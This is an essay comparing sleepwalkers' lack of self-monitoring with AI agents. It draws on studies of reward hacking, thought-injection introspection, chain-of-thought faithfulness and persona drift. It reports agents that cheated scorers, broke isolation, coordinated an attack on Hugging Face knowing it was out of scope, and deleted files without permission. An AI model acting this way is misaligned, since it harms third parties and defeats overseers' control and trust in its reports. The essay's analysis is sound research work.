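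In Levy's example of information that is online but not easily retrieved, a woman has forgotten her wedding anniversary and arranged to go out with friends. While getting dressed, she picks the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. Her knowledge of the date influences her choice, but ordinary cues, like the calendar and the wedding photos in the hallway, haven't brought it to mind. Information can also be easy to retrieve without being online. If she had spent the week somewhere remote, with nothing to remind her, she might not have thought of a date she would have recalled immediately at home.

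Parks resembles the woman with the necklace. If Broughton and colleagues are right about why he drove where he did, his knowledge of the planned visit guided his driving, but his affection for the people he was visiting wasn't available to stop him when he arrived. Levy explains the behavior as a series of learned action scripts. Driving is one such script, and a fairly adaptable one, since it includes stopping at lights and staying in lane. But the scripts couldn't respond to anything outside them, including his mother-in-law's cries.

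So Levy's account is consistent with Parks being able to drive, and it explains why he didn't stop. It predicts that sleepwalkers will do familiar things competently but fail when success depends on connecting the task with something else they know.

### Evaluation without consciousness

King and Carruthers agree with Levy that Parks wasn't responsible, but they don't think this was because he was unconscious of what he was doing. They cite studies of other sleepwalkers in which pathways between the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and regions that control movement were active, while most of the rest of the cortex, including the areas responsible for decisions, was not. The amygdala can still respond to simple signs of threat during sleepwalking, but the rest of the system that evaluates things seems to be off. They conclude that Parks lacked control because sleep had shut down his capacity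 to make decisions and respond to reasons. His actions didn't cohere with his values because sleep had shut those down too, so they played no part in producing what he did.

This explanation allows for a person's values to guide unconscious action, and King and Carruthers argue that they often do. At a party, you can be absorbed in one conversation and still notice when somebody across the room says your name. Something must have been monitoring the other conversations and judging their relevance to you before you were conscious of them. King and Carruthers call this the relevance network. In their view, it compares unattended sights, sounds and memories with a person's standing goals and values, and the most relevant ones get her attention.

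They use this to reinterpret the forgotten anniversary. Perhaps the calendar did activate the woman's knowledge of the date, but it lost the competition for attention to whatever she was planning. In that case, forgetting reflects what she cared about at the time, and her husband might reasonably blame her for it. He would have less reason to blame her if she was overwhelmed with important work than if she was thinking about her fantasy football team. They also discuss Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but can't bring himself to do it. Many readers think Huck deserves credit even though he doesn't know he is acting for a good reason, which Levy has to deny.

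The Parks case can't settle the dispute, since both sides agree about the verdict. Settling it would take evidence that information can be evaluated against a person's values without being broadcast, which King and Carruthers only partly supply. Their account of the forgotten anniversary works if the woman's knowledge became active but lost out to other information. If it never became active, forgetting shows nothing about her priorities. They concede, in the similar case of parents who forget a child in a hot car, that we usually can't tell which of these happened.

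They also go too far when they write that Parks's actions "reflected nothing of his beliefs and values". Parks drove to his in-laws' house, presumably because some part of him had the information that they lived there. Nobody recorded his brain that night, and recordings from other sleepwalkers often show a mixture of sleeping and waking activity, so the evidence doesn't support a complete shutdown. It seems more accurate to say that some of his beliefs guided what he did but most of his values didn't.

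This disagreement affects what we should look for in AI. On Levy's view, we should ask whether information reaches the whole system. Text in an agent's context window looks a bit like a broadcast, because the model can use any of it at every step, but available text isn't always online, in the sense of guiding what the agent does. Suppose a user tells an agent never to delete files without asking. Forty steps later it deletes some files without asking, and when the user asks about the instruction, the agent quotes it word for word. The instruction was easy to retrieve but wasn't guiding the agent when it deleted the files. On King and Carruthers's view, we should ask whether anything in the system weighed the deletion against the instruction, even if the agent's writing shows no sign of it. If something did and favored the deletion, the agent is less like a sleepwalker and more like someone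 who forgot because she was busy with other things.

### Awareness of one's own intention

Suppose a hypnotist tells someone that her arm is getting lighter and will float up. The arm rises, and she says it rose by itself. Riva and colleagues explain such cases with cold control theory. The theory holds that she intends to raise her arm and carries out the intention in the normal way, but lacks the higher-order state (a mental state about another mental state) that would make her aware of the intention.

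Riva and colleagues also report that during hypnotic movements, the supplementary motor area, which is crucial for voluntary action, is less active, while the area that sends commands to the muscles is strongly active. They think this explains why the movements feel involuntary. But the reduced activity could also mean that the intention itself might be weaker or different, and not merely unnoticed.

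Cold control, applied to Parks, would imply that he meant to kill his mother-in-law but didn't know that he meant to. Broughton and colleagues reject anything like this for sleepwalkers in general, writing that there is no evidence that a sleepwalker can carry out an intention formed while awake or form a new one, and that the behavior seems preprogrammed and has to "run itself out". But the woman who emailed her friend three times about dinner seems to have had some kind of intention, and it is hard to see how her emails could have been preprogrammed. If we say she had no intention because she wasn't aware of one, we make the claim that sleepwalkers have no intentions true by definition, and we learn nothing about sleepwalkers from it.

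So cold control might describe her better than it describes Parks. It doesn't fit the man who drove to his parents' house to escape an imagined intruder, because he remembered what he was trying to do.

Cold control and failed integration should look different from the outside. In cold control, planning and execution are intact, so the person should cope well when something unexpected happens, and her mistakes should appear when she explains herself. If integration has failed, the action itself should go wrong as soon as the situation departs from the routine. Most sleepwalkers fit failed integration better, since they do familiar things and often don't respond when someone speaks to them. A hypnotized person, by contrast, listens to the hypnotist and does what he suggests, even when it is new to her.

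An AI system with the cold control deficit would therefore be harder to recognize than one with poor integration. It could complete long and unfamiliar tasks, and the only sign of trouble would be that it described its goals incorrectly.

### Awareness of oneself as the doer

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined asking someone, "Why are you ringing that bell?" If he replies that he didn't know he was ringing it, he wasn't ringing it intentionally. In *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) use her example to argue that a responsible person has to be aware of what she is doing under an appropriate description, which includes being aware of herself as the one doing it. They also describe a man called Brian, who knows that he is bending his index finger but not that he is pulling a trigger. He might well be bending his finger intentionally,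 but he isn't pulling the trigger intentionally.

Brian knows that he is doing something but is wrong about what it is. The bell ringer might be in the same position, if he thinks he is only leaning on a rope. Or he might hear the bell and wonder who is ringing it, in which case he doesn't know that he is the one ringing it. The man with his hands around his wife's neck made the same kind of mistake.

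Mistakes like Brian's are too common to explain sleepwalking by themselves. Everyone who acts also does many things without knowing it, such as wearing down a stair or waking a neighbor. For the comparison to hold, the sleepwalker would have to be unaware of herself as the agent of the main thing she is doing, and the man who drove to his parents doesn't seem to have been unaware that he was the one driving.

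Parks is harder to classify. At the police station he said "I just killed someone with my bare hands", so by then he certainly regarded the killing as something he had done. But he seems to have learned it as a bystander might, by seeing his mother-in-law's face and finding a knife in his own hands. Anscombe held that people normally know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe themselves and work it out. If she was right, then Parks's confession, though accurate about who did it, wasn't the kind of knowledge that an ordinary killer has of his crime. (He may once have had that kind of knowledge and forgotten it, so his words can't tell us much about the moment of the attack.)

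An AI agent that reads its own log and correctly reports "I deleted the files" could be in the same position as Parks at the police station. Whether any AI system represents itself in the first person in some stronger sense is a separate question. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think the answer depends on a theory of such representations that nobody has yet worked out.

### What to look for in an AI system

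The table lists King and Carruthers's proposal separately from Levy's because a system could evaluate its actions without broadcasting the results. The tests in the last column are reconstructions and do not come from any of these authors.

| What is missing | What this predicts about behavior | What one would have to find in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Felt experience | Nothing definite, unless feeling does some work that unfelt information can't do | Evidence that the system feels nothing, for which there is no agreed test |
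| Integration (Levy) | Competence at familiar steps, and failure where the task depends on something else the person knows | Information that the system can state when asked but that doesn't influence its actions when it is relevant, or that influences them but that it can't retrieve |
| Evaluation (King and Carruthers) | Actions that stay the same however much they conflict with what the person values | Actions that don't change when the stakes change, and no internal sign that the system weighed the stakes, although it does weigh them in other circumstances |
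| Awareness of one's own intention (cold control) | Skilled action, even in unexpected situations, with a wrong or missing account of its purpose | An internal representation of a goal that demonstrably steers the system's actions and that the system fails to report, although it can report other things about itself |
| Awareness of oneself as the doer | Treating one's own actions as someone else's, or as things that merely happen | Failure to distinguish its own actions from another agent's when it has the information to do so, with later steps that depend on the mistake |

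## Do AI agents keep track of what they are doing?

AI agents fail to control their own actions in at least two ways. The first, which is like sleepwalking, is losing track: the agent has no accurate representation of what it is doing, or doesn't register that it is the one doing it. Parks had lost track in this way when he attacked his wife's parents. In the second, the agent represents the action correctly and registers that its instructions rule it out, but continues anyway, like somebody who reads and understands a no-trespassing sign and then climbs the fence. Either failure could end with the same deleted files, so we can't tell them apart by the damage.

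### Agents that lost track

In The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel retells two incidents from the AI Village project in which AI agents seem to have lost track of what they were doing. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that he says could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, spent a whole day waiting for a reply to an email it had never sent. It also didn't have the technical problem that the email was supposed to be about.

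In the other incident, the model that was the new leader waited for itself to arrive. According to Hoel, it was reading its own thoughts without realizing that they were its own.

Gemini was wrong about what it had done, and the leader was wrong about its own identity. Agents rely heavily on the text in their context window to keep track of both. If a false line such as "emailed support, waiting for a reply" gets into that text, every later step will treat it as part of the record unless the agent checks its sent folder. This is only a guess at the cause of Gemini's error, but if it is right, Gemini was rather like the sergeant who proofread an empty page.

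The leader's hour of waiting is a good example of an agent failing to recognize that it is the one doing the task, because the information was available and the mistake determined what the leader did next. But other agents had just trained this model, and it may not be typical of the models that companies release. Hoel also doesn't say how many hours agents in the AI Village worked without such confusion, so we can't tell from either incident how often it happens.

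*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) provides a little more evidence. Szeider ran agents built on six models and gave them no task. Each of the 18 runs lasted ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle the agent wrote a private note to itself for the next one. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro decided to test whether it could predict its own behavior. It predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator about predictability in complex systems, but it first read its stored description of itself instead.

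This failure is odd because the agent had its own history in the prompt and could have made the prediction come true by sending the message. It then wrote that it had felt a strong pull to re-ground itself, and that the choice was consistent with its nature. People invent such explanations too. Szeider thinks these patterns probably reflect the training data and architecture rather than genuine self-awareness.

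An agent built on OpenAI's o3 did better. It had written a simulation that it couldn't run, so in its last cycle it went through the code step by step and found four bugs that nobody had pointed out, including a possible division by zero. It planned to fix them, but the run ended there, so we can't tell whether finding them would have changed what it did.

### Agents that knew and went on

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes models from several developers that cheated on tests. They got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup, which researchers call reward hacking. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them and showed awareness that users didn't want this. METR concluded that the models could understand what users want but seemed not to share their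 goals.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the models' answers. A model that disavows cheating when asked must have the information that cheating is unwelcome, but it may not have used that information while it was cheating. The question itself brings the information to mind, just as the woman who forgot her anniversary could have told you the date at any time that week if you had asked her when she got married.

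If forgetting were the problem, a reminder in the prompt should help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a comparison in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt also asked for only those methods that the task's designer likely intended. The increase could be chance, but the reminder doesn't seem to have helped. Still, an instruction in the context window may not affect what an agent does, so these figures fit an agent that overlooks the reminder as well as one that knowingly disregards it. To decide between them, we need to see what agents write during the task, before anybody asks.

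A record of that kind exists for one large incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a benchmark of hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then examined more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with the full chains of thought. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

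METR writes that they did so "despite recognizing that it was out of scope for their assigned tasks". According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary with the same title as the report, the most common reason in their recorded reasoning was that they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of them had a task that an oversight in the benchmark had made impossible, and they spent days on ways to make an illegitimate solution look legitimate. They could hardly have tried to do that without knowing that the solution was illegitimate.

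These agents also kept track of themselves. One chose a pseudonym to distinguish itself from another agent with the same task. Agents that had seen an illegitimate answer counted as "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to hold it against them, and other agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look. So the agents were using facts about their own past and predicting how that past would look to someone else, and none of the sleepwalkers did anything like this.

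At least a few of the agents could also refuse. Commenters discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong quote a paraphrase of one agent's reasoning, which was that the activity was malicious and the agent should avoid it. They also mention an agent that had done much to start the attack but vetoed a plan to manipulate people into helping.

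The investigation had serious limits, and the commenters criticize it harshly. OpenAI could redact the report, and the investigators couldn't query the model responsible for most of the activity. There was so much text that they had to rely on AI agents to read it. Most of these agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. One of them summarized a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. A bias of that kind would tend to understate what the attackers knew, so it does little to undermine the finding that they knew they were out of scope. It casts more doubt on Greenblatt's statement that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

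These agents may not have had any deficit in self-monitoring. The goals they checked their actions against may have been just to get a passing score, in which case the checking worked well and gave them no reason to stop. People had good reason to want them to stop, but that is a complaint about the agents' goals rather than their self-monitoring.

### Planting a thought

A model trained on human writing can produce sentences about itself whether or not they are based on anything inside it. Anthropic therefore tried comparing a model's reports with its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced the results that October, and Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the details. The main experiment worked like this:

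1. The experimenters asked a model to tell them about a word, such as "dust", and recorded its activations. They subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that stood for this one.
2. In an unrelated conversation, they told the model that they could inject thoughts into it and might do so, and asked whether it noticed one.
3. On some trials they added the pattern to the model's activations while it was answering. On others they added nothing.
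4. Another model graded the answers. To succeed, an answer had to be coherent, name the right concept, and report the injected thought *before* using the word itself, so that the model couldn't have worked it out by reading its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best of the models. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injected thought, none of the released Claude models claimed to notice one. Injecting the same patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, so the injections weren't just making it more inclined to say yes.

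Most trials failed, and some of the failures look like losing track. After an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The concept was influencing its answer even as it denied detecting it. With "amphitheaters", it began to write that its mental state was normal, produced the word, and only then wrote that this was odd. It found out about the thought by noticing the result, much as Parks found out about the attack.

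Another variant of the experiment may matter more for working agents, because nobody warns them to look out for planted thoughts. In this variant, researchers asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Injecting a thought raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognized the thought.

A further experiment tested whether a model can tell that an output is its own. The experimenters asked Opus 4.1 what it thought about when it read a sentence about a crooked painting, but they wrote its answer for it, "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, it typically apologized and called it an accident. They then repeated the test, but planted the concept of bread in the model's activations from before the word appeared. This time the model said it had meant the answer and made up a reason, a short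 story in which "bread" came after the line about the painting.

The text was the same both times, so the model must have used some trace of its earlier activity as well as the text. Hoel's claim that a language model reconstructs its reasons from text it has already written is therefore too simple, at least for this model. Anthropic suspects a narrow mechanism that compares the word the model was about to produce with the word that appeared. Such a check would be useful to an agent, but in this experiment the model disowned the word only when asked, and the experimenters could fool it by planting a false trace of earlier activity.

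### A thought, or just something odd?

When a researcher injects a thought by changing a model's activations, the change also puts the model in an unusual state. A model that could detect only the unusual state would score as well as one that could detect the change to its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic.

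Singh and colleagues ran the test on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Anthropic's pattern, with very few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But both also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. The models may have had no better answer available, so the researchers also let them choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no change. Llama did about as well as chance and tended to choose altered activations. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had changed. Gemma-3-27B, another open model, also did fairly well on the original test but failed the new one.

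As Singh and colleagues say, these results don't show that the models can't introspect. The researchers also had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic had already suggested that an anomaly detector might explain the detections, and Lindsey says that his experiments don't directly demonstrate that the model represents its own states. Hoel cites the dispute as a warning against giving functions human names like "introspection" when plainer descriptions are possible, which seems fair.

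Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model must have privileged access, meaning that its report depends on internal states that nobody could recover from the input alone. It must also represent something about its states instead of merely reacting to them. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number passes a threshold. The rule could detect injections reliably, but it wouldn't be monitoring anything as its own state.

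Some earlier evidence doesn't even establish privileged access. In one type of experiment, researchers derive labels from a model's activations and test whether the model can learn to predict them from examples. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers, given only the input words, did at least as well as the models. When the labels had nothing to do with meaning, the models did hardly better than they would have by always guessing the more common label.

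Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced the injection experiment in large open models and found a different weakness. The models could often tell that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably say what. They then made up an answer, usually a common and concrete word like "apple". (One of Lindsey's models also favored "apple" when it reported thoughts that nobody had planted.)

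Other results are more favorable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports moderate detection rates with no false positives in open models. It finds that the ability comes from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that no single simple confound explains it. *Latent Introspection* describes a model that denied any injection in its written answers, although its inner layers carried a clear signal of one that faded in the last layers. When the prompt gave accurate information about how a model might introspect, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The model's answers then carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine possible concepts was present. Perfect identification would take about 3.2 bits if all nine were equally likely, so the model could partly identify the concept as well as detect the injection.

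This resembles the "hidden observer" that Riva and colleagues describe in hypnosis, a separate part of the person that seems to follow what is happening but can't influence it. It also means that a model's denial is weak evidence that the model registered nothing internally.

A separate group of studies tests whether models know how they would behave. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations and concluded that they have some access to facts about themselves that aren't available from their training data. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) makes a similar claim for frontier models without this special training. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could do this by simulating what it would say, without representing any of its own states. *Looking Inward* also found that the models struggled to predict long outputs, such as a story, and an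 agent that makes hundreds of tool calls produces a much longer output than that.

Most of these experiments test for more than self-monitoring requires. A driver can notice that something is wrong on the road and respond to it without detecting a change in her visual cortex. Similarly, a general sense that something is odd might be enough to make an agent stop and look. But confusing a planted thought with a prompt matters when the agent has to distinguish what comes from itself from what comes from outside. The man who tried to pull an attacker's hands off his wife's neck couldn't make this distinction, but Lindsey's models could to some extent. When researchers planted a concept while a model was reading an unrelated sentence, the model could often name the concept and still copy out the sentence correctly.

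### Getting one's own arithmetic wrong

Lindsey also mentions that models can misdescribe how they calculate. In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked a model how it had added two numbers. It described the method taught in school, where you add the ones and carry, although its activations showed that it had computed the sum another way. This looks like sleepwalking, since the model had just done something but didn't correctly report how.

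Waking people also act without knowing why much of the time. Singh and colleagues cite a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who collected evidence that people often make up explanations for their own behavior. In one of their studies, shoppers compared several identical pairs of stockings. They tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

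The shoppers didn't know why they had chosen a particular pair, but they knew they were choosing stockings and could have put them back. They were awake, so not knowing how one's own mind works can't be what sets a sleepwalker apart. Similarly, a model that misdescribes how it adds numbers may still keep good track of the task it needs the sum for. It would be much more worrying if the model were wrong about which numbers it had added.

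### Is a chain of thought a form of monitoring?

A chain of thought could control what the model does because it becomes part of the input for the next step, unlike an explanation given afterwards. Whether it does depends partly on its faithfulness, meaning whether it reflects the considerations that determine the outcome. Researchers test faithfulness by including a clue to the answer in the prompt. If the clue changes the answer but the chain of thought never mentions it, the chain of thought has left out a consideration that affected the outcome.

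Models do sometimes leave clues out, but it seems to depend on how hard the clue is to use. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that when a model needed its chain of thought to make use of a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell. This makes sense. A model can use an easy clue in the course of computing the next word, without writing anything down. With a hard one it has to do the working on paper, so to speak. An agent's chain of thought is therefore probably a good record of what it is doing during the difficult parts of a task and a poor one of whatever has become routine. (Even a good record can be hard to read. In some excerpts from the July incident, METR was unsure what part of the reasoning meant.)

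METR's finding is about whether someone else can tell what the model is doing. The model is monitoring itself only if the text it writes can also change what it does next. In July, many agents recognized that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway, while one agent wrote that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Writing that sentence may have stopped the agent, or whatever made it refuse may also have made it write the sentence. One could find out by editing the text to reverse the judgment and restarting the model from that point. If the next action never changed, the sentence had no influence on it.

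Riva and colleagues are skeptical for another reason. They regard a chain of thought as automatic, because the model produces each step by pattern matching, as it does with any other text. But a step produced automatically can still affect what the model does next. People don't deliberately choose each thought either, and a thought that just occurs to you can still stop you from sending an email. Their stronger argument is that a model can check for consistency only within its context window, so an agent can't check what it is doing against an instruction that is no longer there.

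### How agents do on each of the three capacities

*Representing what one is doing* is the strongest of the three capacities. Hundreds of agents can't divide up a joint project over several days without a usable record of who has done what, so at least some current systems have it. Gemini's unsent email shows that this capacity can also fail completely on something very simple. We don't know how often it fails, and finding out would require counting lapses per hour of ordinary work.

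*Representing oneself as the doer* gets a middling score. The word "I" in a transcript is weak evidence, but the evidence is much stronger when an agent distinguishes itself from another agent with the same task and plans around its own history, because then the representation affects what it does. The "bread" experiment provides some support from inside the model. But the AI Village's leader failed at this without any tampering, and the evidence comes from different models in very different situations, so an agent that manages it in one setting may not manage it in another.

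*Checking the act and being able to stop it* needs two scores, because agents are fairly good at checking but much worse at stopping when they find a problem. They find bugs in their own code and recognize when an action is out of scope. Yet by METR's account, the vast majority of the agents using the message board on the afternoon of July 11 were taking part in the attack. Parks, the sleepwalker, would presumably have been horrified and stopped if someone had made him understand what he was doing. But many of the agents in July already understood, so telling them would probably have made little difference.

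## Is there anything in an AI system that corresponds to the sleepwalker's waking self?

When we call someone a sleepwalker, we contrast her with the same person awake. The woman who emailed her friend at midnight lost the ability to monitor what she was doing during the night and regained it in the morning. An AI agent that fails to monitor itself may have no such waking state to return to, and then it isn't clear what the analogy would contrast it with.

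The waking self plays at least three roles in a case like hers. (The breakdown is a reconstruction, not a published theory.)

1. *Source.* The skills and attitudes at work in the episode come from her. She typed a password that she had learned while awake, and she wrote to someone who was already her friend.
2. *Standard.* The episode is a departure from how she normally acts. Parks was normally careful to lock his door and was close to his mother-in-law.
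3. *Judge.* She wakes, learns what happened, disowns it and takes precautions. The woman found the emails in her sent folder and later cut her dose.

With a sleepwalker, one person plays all three roles, so we rarely need to separate them. In an AI system, different things might play them, or nothing might. The five obvious candidates are the base model before assistant training, the trained assistant character, the same model reading its own log afterwards, a second model that monitors the first, and the developers.

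### The actor and the part

Developers make an AI assistant in two stages. Pre-training on an enormous amount of text produces a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any document. Post-training then teaches it to continue one kind of document especially well, a conversation in which a helpful AI assistant answers a user. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) describes the result as role play in which the model plays the part of an assistant.

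The model's part is less fixed than an actor's, because a program picks each token partly at random and the conversation could continue in many ways from any point. Shanahan therefore thinks of the model as playing a set of characters at once, all consistent with the conversation so far. A user with the right software can rewind the conversation and see what a slightly different character would have said.

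Shanahan thinks an agent's actions are still real when it is role-playing. An agent playing an assistant who sends emails sends real emails, and in that narrow setting he sees little difference between role play and the real thing. But if the agent says it wants to go on existing, he considers this mere role play, because it has no body, personal history or autobiographical memory, and so no "self worth preserving". He adds that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might change this.

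A human actor has a self apart from the role, which would be the obvious counterpart of the sleepwalker's waking self. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses whether a language model has anything similar. On one view, the model is an alien agent with its own goals, and the assistant is a mask. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no goals of its own. Other views fall in between, such as one humanlike character playing another. Marks and colleagues find it useful to explain an AI assistant's behavior by its character traits, but they aren't sure how complete such explanations are.

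Marks and colleagues make two observations about what models write when they aren't speaking as the assistant. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that normally marks a conversation. The model continued the request as if it were a line in a data file instead of writing a poem. Marks and colleagues take behavior like this as evidence against the strong mask view, since no other agent with coherent goals appeared when the assistant was absent.

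In one test, a user flips a coin to decide whether the assistant will solve a dice problem or write a program for poisoning a city's water, and the model completes the *user's* message. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's completions, the coin landed on the dice problem 88% of the time and on the poisoning program 1% of the time. Over many variants of this test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. So something influenced the text even when the assistant wasn't speaking, but the preferences it expressed were the assistant's.

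In The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel asks people who think language models are conscious whether they mean the assistant or the base model ("Consciousness of which persona?"). He says nobody has convincingly explained how experience could belong to the assistant in particular if the assistant is only a role. He may be right, but we can look for a source, a standard and a judge without answering him, because we define each by what it does, not by what it feels.

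The base model is a good candidate for the source of the assistant character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of open models that tracks how far a model is acting as its default assistant. They pushed the activations of two base models in that direction and had the models complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The assistant therefore seems to derive partly from helpful human characters the model learned before assistant training.

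The base model has no standard for judging what the assistant does, because it can continue a saint's diary as readily as a poisoner's. It also can't act as a judge, since post-training changed its weights and it doesn't come back when the assistant finishes a task.

### How steady is the assistant?

The trained assistant is a better candidate for the waking self, provided it is stable enough for behavior to count as a departure from it. The blogger nostalgebraist doubted in 2025 that the assistant was well defined. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), he argued that post-training leaves it an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in from differing descriptions of how assistants behave.

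Lu and colleagues tested this in three open models. They had each model play up to 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and recorded its average activations for each one. They then subtracted the average for these characters from the average for the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. When they pushed a model's activations away from the assistant end of this axis, the model became more likely to take on other identities. When Qwen 3 32B was told it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen". After the push, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

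The assistant is therefore a default character, and models can drift from it without anybody tampering with them. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to it when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position, so a model may return to normal only because the user changed the subject. Lu and colleagues also kept the activations from falling below a typical assistant level. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts designed to change the model's character, with no loss on their tests of ability. They conclude that post-training only loosely ties models to the assistant.

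Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found drift even in coding, where Lu and colleagues had found little. They took real coding sessions, one of them with 9,643 agent steps, copied the context at various points, and asked an unrelated question in each copy, such as what the model's favorite programming language was. A model that would normally say it has no preferences might now choose Python and praise its fast feedback. With context from one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner than they did after meaningless text of the same length. The drift often appeared early and didn't steadily grow.

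The studies measured different things, in sessions of very different lengths, so both could be right. But saying that you like Python is a small departure and not much like sleepwalking. Ding and colleagues define drift as a change in how the model answers, and they don't assume that it has a lasting identity.

The assistant character is still the best candidate for the standard that a sleepwalker's waking self provides, but an agent can act badly without departing from it. For example, an agent can delete the wrong files while staying calm, polite and in character. Parks's attack was shocking partly because it was so unlike him, but we would have to check whether a deletion was unlike the agent.

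### The agent that stopped being Paul

One incident looks like an agent departing from its usual self and then returning to it. In February 2026, an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and handled messages for its user, received an ordinary greeting on the chat service Discord. It replied as if Paul were someone else and denied that it could talk to the user there. After the user pointed out that he was reading its messages on Discord, it went back to chatting normally.

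*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traced this to the software around the model. An agent's program normally puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. Paul's program included the description of Paul when the session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. The model still had plenty of information about Paul because the conversation history was intact.

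In the main experiment, Fraile Navarro gave some agents the description on every turn and others only on the first. All the agents received automated check-in messages and then a greeting from the user. None of the 20 agents that kept the description failed, but 37 of the 40 that lost it did. Those 37 ignored the user, misunderstood which channel they were on or treated Paul as another person. A lively conversation with a human just before the greeting could keep an agent acting as Paul without the description, and putting the description back made agents act as Paul again.

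The agents' apparent recovery was often misleading. Contradicting them, as the original user had, restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 cases. Fraile Navarro also asked agents that seemed to have recovered whom he was talking to. Only 1 of 18 answered primarily as Paul, and the others mostly said they were Claude. All 17 of the agents that had kept the description answered primarily as Paul. He devised this scoring after the coders disagreed, but the original scoring gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

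If Paul is the waking self, the agent fell asleep when it lost his description, and most of the agents that seemed to recover were still asleep. But post-training produced the character Claude, so one could equally say that the agent had been playing Paul and then stopped. A sleepwalker's family knows which of her two states is normal, but nothing in the experiment establishes whether the agent's normal state is Claude or Paul, the character the user wanted.

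### The morning after

Suppose the agent from the earlier example, whose user told it to ask before deleting files, deletes a folder of photographs at step 40 without asking. The next morning the user opens a new session of the same model and gives it the log. The model writes, "I deleted your photographs without permission. I'm sorry. I should have asked first." This looks very much like a sleepwalker finding out what she did.

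The new session does fill the waking self's role as the source of the behavior. It runs on the same weights as the old session, so it still has whatever skills and tendencies produced the deletion.

Whether it also provides a standard depends on how it acts, which we can't learn from the apology. Shanahan's point about rewinding suggests a test that nobody could run on Parks. The user could restore the files, put the model back at step 39 and run it a hundred times. If it deleted the photographs in three runs, the deletion would be unusual for this model in that situation, but if it did so in ninety, the deletion would be its normal behavior and the apology would be misleading.

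The new session seems to be a judge, since it learns what happened, condemns it and says "I". Like the woman with her emails, it has no memory of the act and learned about it from a record, so the missing memory can't be the whole difference between them. But she remembered going to bed, and her amnesia was a gap in a life she otherwise remembered. The new session has the log but no memory of an earlier life in which the deletion could be a gap.

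The "I" in the apology is also weak evidence that the agent recognizes the act as its own. Whether Fraile Navarro's agents spoke as Paul or as Claude depended largely on the system prompt, even though they had much the same history in context. He didn't test admissions of fault, but an agent's willingness to say "I did it" might also depend on the session's setup. One could check by giving the new session a log of deletions by a completely different model. If it apologized just as readily, it wouldn't be recognizing anything as its own.

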